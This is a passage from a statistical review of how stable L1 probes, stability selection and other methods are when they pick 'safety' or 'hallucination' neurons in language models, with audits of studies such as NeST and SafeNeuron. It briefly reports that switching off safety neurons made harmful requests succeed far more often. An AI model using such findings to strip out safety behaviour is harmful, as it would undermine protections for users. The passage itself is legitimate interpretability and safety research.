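At ρ = 0.99, even a small L2 term (μ = 0.1) raises it from 0.004 to 0.04, about seven times the standard error for 500 prompts. Two equally good near-duplicate neurons would then almost always both be selected.

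Zou and Hastie compared the elastic net with the lasso on simulated data with 15 useful inputs, in three groups of five near-copies, and 25 useless ones. The lasso selected a median of 11 inputs and the elastic net selected 16. The elastic net also predicted better, with a median squared error of 34.5 compared with 46.6 for the lasso.

The elastic net produces a longer list of neurons and requires choosing a second penalty strength. Zou and Hastie used cross-validation to choose the L2 penalty for prostate cancer data with eight clinical measurements. The chosen penalty was so strong that the elastic net was equivalent to scoring each measurement separately by its correlation with the outcome. The method then ignores how the inputs relate to each other, much like the quick one-neuron scores that Gurnee and colleagues compared with L1 probes. And if near-duplicates always enter together, the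 list can identify a group of neurons that predicts harm, but not which neuron in the group the model uses.

### Stability selection

Another approach is to repeat the selection on many subsamples and keep the neurons selected most often. In stability selection, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann define it, a researcher draws a random half of the training examples, runs the lasso or another selection method, and records the selected inputs. About 100 repetitions are enough in practice. The final list contains every input selected in at least a fraction π of the runs, where π is usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

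The method comes with a bound on errors. If each run selects q of p inputs on average, and V is the number of irrelevant inputs on the final list, then for π above one-half

expected V ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

At its stricter setting, SIREN's rule selects about 36 units per layer on Llama-3.2-1B. If each half-sample run selected 36 of 2,048 units and π were 0.9, the bound would be 36² / (0.8 × 2,048), or 0.79 irrelevant units in that layer. At the looser setting, with 263 units per layer, the bound would be 42. It can exceed one because it is an expected count, as *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out.

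The bound assumes that the selection method does no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept, and that the irrelevant inputs are exchangeable, which implies that each is equally likely to enter the list. The second assumption is implausible for neurons, since an irrelevant neuron that correlates with a relevant one enters more often than one that does not. *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) avoids this assumption by running the selection on both halves of each random split and instead bounding the number of inputs on the final list that a single run would rarely select. This guarantee is about reproducibility, so a neuron that merely tracks profanity could easily make the list if profanity is common in the harmful examples.

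Meinshausen and Bühlmann also offer a version for correlated inputs, the randomized lasso, which randomly increases each input's penalty in every run. They prove that it can avoid irrelevant inputs and find those with large enough weights even when the irrepresentable condition fails. In the gene example, all six intact genes ranked above the shuffled ones with the randomized lasso, but only three stood out with the plain lasso. The proof requires that no small group of inputs be close to redundant, so it does not cover near-duplicate neurons.

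Sylvia Richardson was more cautious in the discussion of *Stability Selection*. On the same vitamin data, only one gene passed the 0.9 threshold at the recommended settings. In simulations where some relevant inputs correlated strongly with irrelevant ones, stability selection found most of the relevant inputs only if it also selected many irrelevant ones.

### How interchangeable neurons split the vote

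When two neurons carry the same signal, stability selection can make both look unnecessary. J. T. Kent wrote in the discussion of *Stability Selection* that if each of two similar inputs enters about half of the runs, a researcher "might falsely conclude that neither variable is needed".

In the two-neuron example with 500 prompts, each run uses 250. Suppose two equally good neurons have a correlation of 0.99 and neither happens to do better on the full 500 prompts. Each then enters about 77% of the runs, so a threshold of 0.9 drops both, even though every run selects at least one of them. If we allow for chance differences between the neurons, a threshold of 0.9 would drop both in about 42% of training sets and keep just one in the rest. At a correlation of 0.999, it would drop both in about 70%. A threshold of 0.6 would almost always keep at least one.

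Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove a version of this for two noisy copies of an important hidden signal and a separate, weaker input. As the sample grows and the copies become more alike, the share of runs that select each copy approaches one-half, while the share that select the weaker input approaches one. In a simulation with ten copies, many weaker inputs ranked above all the copies, although any copy alone would have predicted the outcome better than any input that wasn't a copy. Similarly, stability selection could drop the neurons that best predict harm because many of them carry the same signal, and keep a weaker neuron that has no close substitute.

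Chance differences in a dataset can lead an L1 penalty to select one of two correlated inputs much more often than the other. In the discussion of *Stability Selection*, Paul Kirk, Alexandra Lewin and Michael Stumpf report simulating 1,000 datasets in which two relevant inputs had a correlation of 0.8. In some datasets, the first input was selected in nearly every run and the second in few. In others, the reverse happened or neither input stood out. Because all the subsamples come from the same dataset, an input that happens to predict slightly better in the full data tends to do so in the half-size subsamples too. A neuron selected in 95% of the runs on one set of prompts could therefore be replaced by a near-duplicate on a new set.

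One solution, used by Faletto and Bien, is to record how often a run selects at least one member of a cluster of similar inputs, so that the copies don't split the vote. A researcher must know the clusters in advance or estimate them, for example by grouping highly correlated neurons, and the result then depends on the correlation cutoff. Large clusters are also more likely to be selected by chance. If 100 irrelevant neurons each entered 2% of the runs independently, at least one would appear in 87% of the runs. To tell whether a cluster's share of runs is high, a researcher would have to compare it with the shares of random clusters of the same size.

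## What did an audit of one L1-selected set of neurons find?

The fullest audit of an L1-selected list of neurons concerns hallucination, not harmfulness. Cavus and colleagues reran a method for finding neurons that signal a false answer, then tested whether the selected neurons were stable, whether other neurons could replace them, and whether they affected the model's answers. The method uses the same kind of probe as SIREN, but on far more neurons and with far fewer examples.

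### The original method and its claims

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *H-Neurons*. They take questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz set, and randomly sample ten answers to each from a model. They keep 1,000 questions that the model gets right every time and 1,000 that it gets wrong every time without declining to answer. This removes questions that the model got right or wrong only by chance.

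For every feed-forward neuron, they measure how large its output is compared with that of its whole block:

contribution = length of the neuron's own output vector / length of the block's output vector

They average this over the tokens that state the answer and, separately, over the other tokens. They then train an L1 probe to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else, including the answer tokens of true ones. This discourages the probe from selecting neurons that respond to any factual statement, true or false. Gao and colleagues choose the penalty strength that maximizes the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed. They call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

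In Gemma 3 4B, about 35 of the 348,160 neurons qualify as H-Neurons. A classifier that uses only these neurons correctly classifies 76.9% of TriviaQA answers, compared with 62.0% for the same number of random neurons. Gao and colleagues report similar gains in five other models, except that H-Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B did worse than random neurons on questions about invented things (43.1% compared with 50.6%).

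They also conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", since amplifying them generally made models more willing to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons emerge during pre-training, since the probes also worked on the models' base versions.

The comparison with random neurons supports the detection claim but can't establish the localization claim, because a random set of 35 neurons will usually miss any good substitutes among the other 348,000.

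### Detection in the audit

Cavus and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3 4B and a medical variant, MedGemma 4B, which has the same number of neurons. They took 2,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (general questions from the web). They trained a separate probe for each combination of model and question set.

They changed the original procedure in ways that affect the lists. They counted a refusal as a wrong answer, used one fixed penalty and listed every neuron with a nonzero weight, whatever its sign. Some of their neurons may therefore signal that the model is declining to answer, or that its answer is right. Their lists are also shorter, with 2 to 10 neurons. They did not compare these lists with the original one, so the audit tests this kind of procedure rather than the original list.

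The table gives each probe's AUROC, which is the chance that a random false answer gets a higher score than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.811 (9 neurons) | 0.974 (8 neurons) | 0.628 (4 neurons) |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.735 (4 neurons) | 0.955 (7 neurons) | 0.612 (2 neurons) |

A handful of neurons can therefore detect false answers, though only weakly on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues write that their results on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones, but the figures aren't comparable because theirs are AUROC minus 0.5, while the original ones are the accuracy of H-Neurons minus that of random neurons. They also attribute the original figures to a different model family, although the gains they quote (14.9, 15.0 and 11.0 points) match those Gao and colleagues report for Gemma 3 4B.

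### Are the neurons stable and unique?

Cavus and colleagues ran three checks on each list of neurons selected from Gemma 3 4B. They looked for unselected neurons whose correlation with a selected one was above 0.7. They repeated the selection on five bootstrap resamples and computed the average Jaccard overlap between the resulting lists. They also trained a probe with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across similar neurons, and counted how many of the L1-selected neurons were among its highest-ranked ones. For TriviaQA they used a second run, which selected 10 neurons instead of 9.

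| Question set | Neurons selected | With a correlate above 0.7 | Bootstrap Jaccard overlap | Also top-ranked with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

If the lists from different resamples are about equally long, these overlaps mean that two lists share roughly 64% of their neurons on TriviaQA, 82% on BioASQ and 62% on NQ-Open. Chance can't explain this, since two random lists of ten neurons would have an expected overlap of about 0.00001. The probe is finding real structure, but a third or more of the list changes on two of the three question sets.

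New questions would probably change the lists more than resampling did. A bootstrap resample contains about 63% of the distinct examples in the original data, and about 63% of those also appear in any other resample. The lists therefore overlap partly because the probes were trained on many of the same answers.

The instability also appears in models other than Gemma. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar probes on five models from other developers or families and found an average Jaccard overlap of 0.467 between random seeds, nearly identical to the TriviaQA figure.

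For Gemma 3 4B, the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists share four neurons (an overlap of 0.286), the TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists share one (0.077), and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists share none. Cavus and colleagues call both nonzero overlaps statistically significant, but even one match would be unlikely by chance, with a probability of about 1 in 9,000 for lists of ten and four neurons drawn at random from 348,160. Lists from two bootstrap resamples of the same TriviaQA questions overlap by only 0.47, so much of the difference between the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists may be selection noise.

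A few neurons do recur across lists. For example, neuron 4146 in layer 16 is on Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ lists and on MedGemma's BioASQ list. Cavus and colleagues propose it as a target for further tests, but note that it may only represent a group of correlated neurons.

The probe trained on NQ-Open also reaches an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although it shares no neurons with the probe trained on BioASQ. Different neurons can therefore carry much of the same signal, which is evidence against the claim that either set of neurons localizes hallucination.

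*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing selected neurons with random ones from the same layer. The study used medical questions in four models and ranked neurons by how well each separated true from false answers. The selected neurons did better mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and random sets matched them by 300 neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 500 random neurons gave an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe and 0.815 for the whole layer. SPIN showed the same pattern on film reviews.

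### A different penalty gives a different list

Nguyen's replication, *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, varied the penalty, which Cavus and colleagues did not do. Nguyen trained an L1 probe on the same 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B and found 38 with positive weights. According to the project's results page, *Current results*, these 38 neurons classify 76.5% of 780 new answers correctly, almost the same as the original 76.9%.

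Even if all ten neurons from the audit's second TriviaQA run were among these 38, the Jaccard overlap would be only 10/38, or 0.26. The number of neurons that "encode" hallucination in this model therefore depends partly on the settings.

Even the neuron with the largest weight in Nguyen's probe, neuron 4288 in layer 20, appears at only three of the nine penalty strengths on the *Current results* page and drops out when the penalty is loosened. Its weight is 1.65 times the next largest. A researcher who had tried only one strength could easily have named it the model's main hallucination neuron.

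### Does switching the neurons off matter?

To test the causal claim, Cavus and colleagues zeroed or doubled the selected neurons' activations while the model answered 500 held-out questions, with five random seeds. They compared the results with a layer-matched random control. The table gives the share of answers judged correct.

| Model and question set | Unchanged | Selected set to zero | Selected doubled | Random control |
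|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

On TriviaQA, switching off the selected neurons lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, and switching off random neurons as a control lowers it by 1.4. The difference of one point is five questions in 500. On BioASQ, switching off the selected neurons lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, while switching off random neurons raises it by 1.8. Switching off random neurons changed accuracy about as much as switching off the selected ones, so these results are weak evidence that the selected neurons have a special role.

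Cavus and colleagues conclude otherwise, citing p-values below 0.001 for TriviaQA and of 0.026 for BioASQ. These come from McNemar's test, which considers only the questions whose result changes. If b answers go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

The test compares intervening on the selected neurons with not intervening. It doesn't involve the random control, so a low p-value can't show that the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

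The p-values may also be too low. A drop of 0.9 points on 500 questions is a net loss of about 4.5 correct answers (b − c), and a p-value of 0.026 requires a test statistic of about 5. Together, these figures imply that only about 4 answers changed in total (b + c), which is impossible because the total can't be smaller than the net loss. The figures are consistent if the five seeds were pooled, with a net loss of about 22 answers and about 100 changes among 2,500. But if the seeds reuse the same questions, those 2,500 results aren't independent, and the test overstates the evidence.

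If H-Neurons promote false answers, switching them off should make a model more accurate, but accuracy fell in both models. It also fell when the neurons were twice as active. General disruption would explain both results, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the interventions damaged the models' other abilities. Their lists might also include neurons that help with true answers, because they kept neurons with negative weights.

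The random control does not test the localization claim. A better control would switch off unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. Cavus and colleagues propose this control but did not run it. If it had the same effect as switching off the selected neurons, those neurons would be replaceable in the model's computation as well as in the probe.

### How demanding are the checks?

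Cavus and colleagues offer their checks as a minimum standard for claims about localization. They treat a list of neurons as suspect if more than about 30% of them have a correlation above 0.7 with another neuron, if the bootstrap overlap is below 0.7, or if fewer than half of them rank highly in a probe trained with an L2 penalty. They describe these thresholds as empirical guidelines, and each has problems.

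The correlation check lacks a base rate. With 348,160 neurons to search, most neurons might have a correlate above 0.7, whether or not the probe selects them. Sampling noise alone would not produce such high values, since chance correlations reach only about 0.2 with 500 answers. The contribution score, however, creates some correlation by itself, because every neuron in a layer has the same denominator. Suppose that the neurons' own outputs vary independently of each other and of the block's output. If the logarithm of a neuron's output has variance v and the logarithm of the block's output has variance u, two neurons' log scores correlate at

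u / (u + v)

When u is half of v, this gives a score of 0.33 for neurons that have nothing else in common. u would have to be more than twice v for the scores to reach 0.7 this way, so the denominator probably isn't the whole explanation, but it makes the threshold easier to pass.

A correlation of 0.7 also does not establish whether the other neuron could replace the selected one. If the selected neuron correlates at 0.5 with the label, a neuron that correlates at 0.7 with the selected neuron could have any correlation with the label from −0.27 to 0.97. The next step would be to remove the selected neurons, retrain the probe and see whether it performs as well. The transfer results and the random sets of Vankadaru and colleagues are better evidence that substitutes exist than the finding that 19 of 22 neurons exceed the threshold.

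The stability threshold of 0.7 is strict for short lists. Two lists of four neurons that share three have an overlap of 0.6, so the NQ-Open list could pass only if many pairs of resamples gave identical lists. The BioASQ list failed by 0.01, and five resamples are too few to reliably distinguish that from a pass. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) used an elastic net to select 100 diagnosis codes from medical records to predict opioid use disorder. The average bootstrap overlap was 0.689, with a standard deviation of 0.085. That average would also have narrowly failed, while two other selection methods scored 0.95 or more.

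An average overlap also doesn't show which neurons are stable. A TriviaQA list of ten might contain six neurons that return in every run and four that are always new, which gives an overlap of 0.43. The overlap would be similar, about 0.45, if each run drew its ten at random from the same 16 interchangeable neurons. Only the six recurring neurons in the first case would be worth studying individually. To tell such cases apart, *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026) reports how often each input returns, along with the Jaccard overlap, the size of each list and the share of resamples that reproduce the original list exactly.

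Bootstrap selection frequencies can themselves be biased. In a simulation in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025), the lasso's selection rate for an input differed systematically between the bootstrap resamples and the original fits. Using subsamples instead left the bias largely unchanged.

Resampling the finished data also misses part of the variation, because the model's answers are random. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) defines stability as robustness to both the sampling of the data and the randomness of the algorithm. The two NQ-Open runs in the audit had AUROCs of 0.628 and 0.702, and Cavus and colleagues attribute such differences to variation in which neurons the L1 probe selects. They don't report the overlap between the lists from repeated runs, which would have measured the stability of the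 whole procedure.

The L2 comparison is the hardest to interpret. The L2 penalty splits weight among neurons that can substitute for each other, so a neuron with many substitutes can rank low even if it predicts well. The L2 ranking may also be unstable, because there are so few answers for 348,160 neurons. When it disagrees with the L1 list, we therefore can't tell which is wrong.

### What carries over to harmfulness

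This audit differs from SIREN most in its number of examples. The audit's probes had at least 174 neurons for every question, whereas the probes that Jiao and colleagues trained on Llama-3.2-1B had about 92 examples for every unit, roughly 16,000 times as many examples per unit as in the audit.

Selection in SIREN should therefore vary much less between random samples of the same data. Training a separate probe on each layer also reduces this variation, because a unit can't be dropped in favor of a similar one in another layer. In the audit, a single probe covered all 34 layers, so it could select a neuron in layer 20 instead of a similar one in layer 16.

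The bootstrap overlaps of 0.45 to 0.69 are thus a poor guide to the stability of SIREN's selection. They may be a better guide for harmfulness probes trained on a few thousand prompts and hundreds of thousands of neurons. Even with SIREN's data, units with weights near the selection threshold could be added or dropped after a small change.

A strong signal may also make the list of selected neurons more stable. The BioASQ list was the most stable of the three, and its probe was by far the most accurate. But that probe transferred badly, with AUROCs of 0.626 on TriviaQA and 0.646 on NQ-Open. It may have learned something specific to BioASQ, such as a type of question that the model tends to get wrong. A list of harmfulness neurons could likewise be stable because the probe learned something specific to its dataset.

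No comparable audit of an L1 harmfulness probe appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest recent work, *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026), examines linear safety probes on sparse autoencoder features. These features are the units of a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of learned directions. Mei and Ma used 1,800 prompts from WildGuardMix, 1,200 of them for training, and changed the test prompts in ways that preserved the request, such as adding an irrelevant sentence.

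Features that repeatedly responded to these changes contributed about twice as much to the shift in the probe's score as the features with the largest weights. Large weights are therefore a poor guide to which features change a safety probe's output when someone rephrases a request. Mei and Ma kept each trained probe fixed, so the comparisons do not show whether retraining would give the largest weights to the same features.

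## Are the same neurons chosen with another seed, dataset or layer?

Behrouzi and colleagues retrained their harmfulness probes and compared the lists of neurons from different runs, which Mei and Ma did not do. Their method, NeST, reads feed-forward neurons and uses no L1 penalty, so its lists can vary for different reasons than SIREN's.

### How NeST draws the line

NeST lists the neurons whose probe weights stand far above the average for their layer. To measure how far, Behrouzi and colleagues standardize the weights:

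z = (w − average weight in the layer) / standard deviation of the weights in the layer

A neuron is selected if its weight is positive and its z exceeds a threshold, which appears to be 3 in the main experiments. Every selected neuron therefore counts towards "harmful", whereas SIREN also selects units that count against it.

If the weights followed a normal distribution, 0.13% of neurons would pass. The real share is higher, at least in Llama-3.2-1B. One experiment trained a separate update for every neuron on the list, using 1.4 million parameters in total. Each update has 2,048 entries, so the list must contain about 680 neurons, or 0.26% of the 262,144 candidates (16 feed-forward blocks, each with two expansions of 8,192 neurons). Two random lists of this size would have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.0013.

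Behrouzi and colleagues ran two stability tests. In the first, they changed the random seed for training the probe and kept the prompts, model and threshold the same. In the second, they replaced the harmful prompts from CatHarmfulQA with those from LLM-LAT's harmful-dataset and kept the benign prompts and the probe's settings the same.

| Model | Overlap with a new seed | Overlap with new harmful prompts |
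|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4% | 93.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 73.5% | 89.3% |
| Phi-4 | 68.4% | 91.7% |
| gemma-2b-it | 78.9% | 88.7% |
| gemma-7b-it | 85.9% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.1% | 91.5% |
| Average | 76.8% | 90.2% |

If the lists are equally long, an overlap of 63.3% means that 78% of each list is also in the other, and an overlap of 90.5% means that 95% is. In Llama-3.2-1B, about 650 of the 680 neurons are selected again when the seed changes. Behrouzi and colleagues do not report how many seeds they compared or how much the overlap varied between pairs of runs.

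Most of these figures exceed the bootstrap overlaps of 0.45 to 0.69 for hallucination neurons, but changing the seed is a less demanding test than bootstrap resampling because the prompts stay the same. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), by contrast, changing the seed changed the sample of toxic and harmless texts, and the overlap between the chosen sparse autoencoder features was 0.86.

### Why does the seed matter at all?

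An L1 probe trained to the minimum of its loss selects the same neurons with every seed, apart from exact ties. Without a penalty, the loss may have no minimum, because a layer has thousands of neurons and a probe can often use them to separate its training prompts perfectly. The probe can then keep lowering the loss by making its weights larger, so the final weights depend on where training started and when it stopped. Behrouzi and colleagues call the probe's training stochastic, which is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it.

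The starting point can leave a trace in the final weights. In gradient descent, each step adds a weighted sum of the training prompts' activation vectors to the probe's weights, so

final weights = starting weights + weighted sum of activation vectors

Suppose that neurons 812 and 2077 have identical activations. Each training step then changes their weights by the same amount, so if the weights start 0.02 apart, they finish 0.02 apart. This gap can put one neuron on the list and leave the other off only if their weights are near the cutoff. An L1 penalty is more likely to select one of two nearly identical neurons and not the other.

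The cutoff also turns small changes in the weights into much larger changes in the list. Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution and the list takes every neuron more than three standard deviations above the average. The expected overlap between two runs then depends on how closely their weights correlate:

| Correlation between the two runs' weights | Expected overlap of the lists |
|---|---|
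| 0.999 | 0.89 |
| 0.995 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.43 |

The overlap falls this quickly because most of the selected neurons have weights close to the cutoff. In a normal distribution, half of the values more than 3 standard deviations above the mean are below 3.21. The average overlap between seeds in NeST, 76.8%, is about what we would expect if the weights from different seeds correlated at 0.995. This comparison is rough because the weights in at least one model have more extreme values than a normal distribution would.

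Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the variation between seeds mainly to "near-threshold or redundant neurons". The calculation above makes that plausible, and they could test it by reporting the z-scores of the neurons selected with one seed but not another. A drop from 3.1 to 2.9 would support their explanation, while a drop from 5 to 1 would count against it.

Their experiments with other thresholds suggest that the neurons just below the cutoff are useful too. After retraining, attacks succeeded 0.54% of the time with a threshold of 2, 1.1% with 3 and 3.7% with 4. If the weights were normally distributed, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 would make the list about 17 times as long. The number of "safety neurons" therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which has a modest effect on how well the retraining works.

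### Why did new prompts change the list less than a new seed?

In nine of the ten models, the list of selected neurons changed less with new harmful prompts than with a new seed. The gap was largest in Qwen2.5-14B, where the overlap was 93.3% between datasets and 67.4% between seeds. Behrouzi and colleagues take the high overlap between datasets as a sign that the neurons reflect "general harmfulness recognition and refusal behavior", but their experiments do not test other possible explanations.

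The most likely reason that overlap was higher between datasets than between seeds is that both dataset runs used the same seed. The runs kept the "probing configuration" fixed, and if this included the seed, both probes started from the same weights. Any effect of those weights that remained after training would have pushed the same borderline neurons onto both lists. If the seeds had differed too, the comparison would have included both sources of variation, and the overlap between datasets should have been no higher than the overlap between seeds.

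If so, the 90.2% overstates how well two research groups would agree if each chose its own harmful prompts and its own seed. Based on the two averages, a reasonable guess is that changing both prompts and seed would give an overlap of 0.70 to 0.75. It would be near 0.70 if the two changes affect neurons independently, and near 0.75 if they mostly affect the same borderline neurons.

Both runs also used the same benign prompts, which were reasoning questions from Natural Reasoning and made up half of the training data. A neuron that is mostly inactive on reasoning questions but active on most other text could get a large weight with either set of harmful prompts. Both harmful datasets contain direct requests rather than elaborate jailbreaks, so they may differ little.

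Borderline neurons can't explain the pattern by themselves, because they magnify any change in the weights, whether it comes from the seed or the prompts. But they can make a tiny difference look large. Under the normal model, weight correlations of about 0.995 between seeds and 0.999 between datasets would be enough to produce the two averages.

Behrouzi and colleagues also reused the neuron lists from their ten text-only models in fine-tuned versions of those models, including a medical and a Korean version. Retraining the listed neurons cut the average attack success rate from 53.8% to 0.8%. This shows that an old list stays useful after fine-tuning, but they did not select neurons again in the fine-tuned models, so it is unknown whether a new probe would select the same ones.

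### A case where the dataset matters far more

Nearly all the selected neurons changed with the dataset in a study of a different concept, whether a text was written by a human or an AI. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) used L1 probes to make this distinction. Their "neurons" are the 9,216 residual-stream coordinates at one token position across the 12 layers of BERT, an older language model. They trained separate probes on text from six AI generators, with 15 runs per generator, covering three seeds and five data splits.

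Runs on the same generator had average overlaps of 0.67 to 0.76. To compare generators, Blicharz and Grunwald kept only the coordinates that appeared in at least 12 of the 15 runs. The resulting lists of 45 to 62 coordinates had an average overlap of 0.073 between generators, and some pairs shared none. This is more than the roughly 0.003 expected by chance, but most of the coordinates change with the generator.

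The overlaps within a generator are probably close to a best case. Any two training sets shared at least three-quarters of their examples, and Blicharz and Grunwald chose the penalty and sample size to maximize the lowest overlap.

Coordinates selected on some generators still worked fairly well on others, even though the lists for different generators barely overlapped. Probes whose coordinates were selected without one family of generators were 76.3% to 93.7% accurate on that family, compared with 88.6% to 99.7% for probes that used every coordinate. A harmfulness probe could behave similarly if one dataset contained mostly weapons requests and another mostly insults, which would be a much bigger change than the one in the NeST test.

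Small samples also make the lists less stable. *RACE* (2026) ranked neurons in a version of Qwen3-4B by their scores on coding problems. The top 1% of feed-forward neurons based on 100 problems had an overlap of 0.82 with the top 1% based on all 378. With 200 or more problems, the overlap was above 0.89. Some of this overlap arises because the smaller samples were part of the full set.

### Ten datasets and four methods

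In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, using harmful prompts, of four methods for finding "safety regions", parts of a model that supposedly control its safety behavior. None of the methods uses a probe. SNIP and Wanda, which they treat as one method with two scores, rank individual weights. SafeNeuron ranks neurons. NLSR ranks weights in small matrices added to the model during safety training, and SafeLayer looks for a block of consecutive layers.

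For each of the three methods that rank units, they found one region with each of ten datasets and measured the overlap of all ten regions. They then removed from every region the units that the same method marks as important for ordinary queries, and measured the overlap again. The ranges below cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cutoffs.

| Method | Unit | Overlap of ten regions | After removing units important for ordinary queries |
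|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Added weight | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Most of the agreement between SafeNeuron's ten lists came from neurons that this method would select for almost any text. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16 after neurons that were also important for ordinary queries were removed. An overlap of 0.62 means that for every 100 neurons on at least one list, 62 were on all ten. Even if every neuron removed came from those 62, about 55 of them had to be removed for the overlap to fall to 0.16. At least 88% of the neurons that all ten lists shared were therefore also important for ordinary queries. The same calculation gives at least 82% to 85% in the other three models.

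### How SafeNeuron picks its neurons

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, developed the method that Li and colleagues call SafeNeuron. They define a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix, in attention as well as in the feed-forward block. For each harmful query, they measure

importance = length of (layer output without the neuron − normal layer output)

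The method selects a neuron only if its importance exceeds a threshold for every harmful query in the set. It needs no labels and, unlike a probe, no harmless examples for comparison.

The "every query" rule makes the list sensitive to the sample. Li and colleagues used 200 queries per dataset. If a neuron has a 99% chance of passing on each harmful query, independently of the others, its chance of passing on all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. A neuron that is important for any text passes every time, so the rule favors general-purpose neurons. This would explain why the overlap fell sharply when Li and colleagues removed them.

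Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem. They used the same method on Wikipedia text to find "foundation neurons", then retrained only the safety neurons that were not among them. This made safety more robust to later fine-tuning but did not fully protect it, which they attribute to having too few safety neurons that were not also foundation neurons.

Switching off the neurons on their lists nevertheless had a large effect on behavior. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching off about 0.5% of neurons raised the average success rate of harmful requests from 4.2% to 87.2%, compared with 6.0% for the same number of random neurons. Average accuracy on two tests of general ability fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%, which is surprising if most of the consistently selected neurons are also important for ordinary queries. One possible explanation is that a neuron can change a layer's output without being needed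 for a correct answer. Another is that the lists in the two studies differ, since Li and colleagues took a fixed number of top-ranked neurons per query instead of using a threshold.

The list changes even more between languages than between datasets. Zhao and colleagues compared safety neurons for English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese queries and found that typically less than 30% of one language's list appeared in another's. For lists of equal length, this means a Jaccard overlap below 0.18.

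### Why ten lists overlap less than two

The ten-way overlap is the number of neurons on all ten lists divided by the number on at least one. It is a much stricter measure than the overlap between two lists. Suppose ten lists of 100 neurons share 90, and each also has 10 neurons that appear on no other list. Any two lists then have an overlap of 90/110, or 0.82, but the ten-way overlap is 90/190, or 0.47.

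This lets us compare SafeNeuron with NeST. SafeNeuron's ten-way overlaps of 0.48 to 0.62 correspond to pairwise overlaps of 0.82 to 0.89 if each neuron that varies appears in only one list, as in this example, or 0.87 to 0.91 if every neuron in a common pool has the same chance of entering each list. NeST's overlaps between two datasets are 0.84 to 0.95.

The two studies therefore found similar stability before removing any neurons but drew opposite conclusions. Behrouzi and colleagues call their selection stable, while Li and colleagues conclude that current techniques "fail to reliably identify a stable, dataset-agnostic safety region". The overlaps after removing the neurons important for ordinary queries support Li and colleagues' conclusion more strongly. They correspond to pairwise overlaps of about 0.45 to 0.54 under the first assumption and 0.70 to 0.74 under the second.

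NeST has no equivalent of this step. Its probe compares harmful prompts with benign ones, so a neuron that responds equally to all text should not get a large weight. But the only benign prompts are reasoning questions, so a neuron that matters for other ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe, could still be selected.

### Dataset order and type of harm

Li and colleagues also measured how the overlap fell as they added datasets one at a time. For SafeNeuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with neurons important for ordinary queries removed from the lists, the last dataset lowered the overlap by 3.3% in one order and by 23.7% in the reverse order. The final overlap across all ten datasets is the same in either order, but a researcher who saw only the first order might think that the set of shared neurons had stabilized.

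This is because nine of the ten datasets were samples from one source, PKU-SafeRLHF-QA. The tenth, which came last in the reverse order, was the dataset from the original study. Its list of neurons overlapped less with each of the other nine lists than any two of those nine overlapped with each other. Using several samples from one source can make a list look more stable than it is.

However, even samples from the same source gave quite different lists. The final overlap was 0.19, so if the 23.7% is a relative drop, the nine similar lists had an overlap of only about 0.25 before it. Most of the instability in this model therefore came from drawing different prompts of the same kind.

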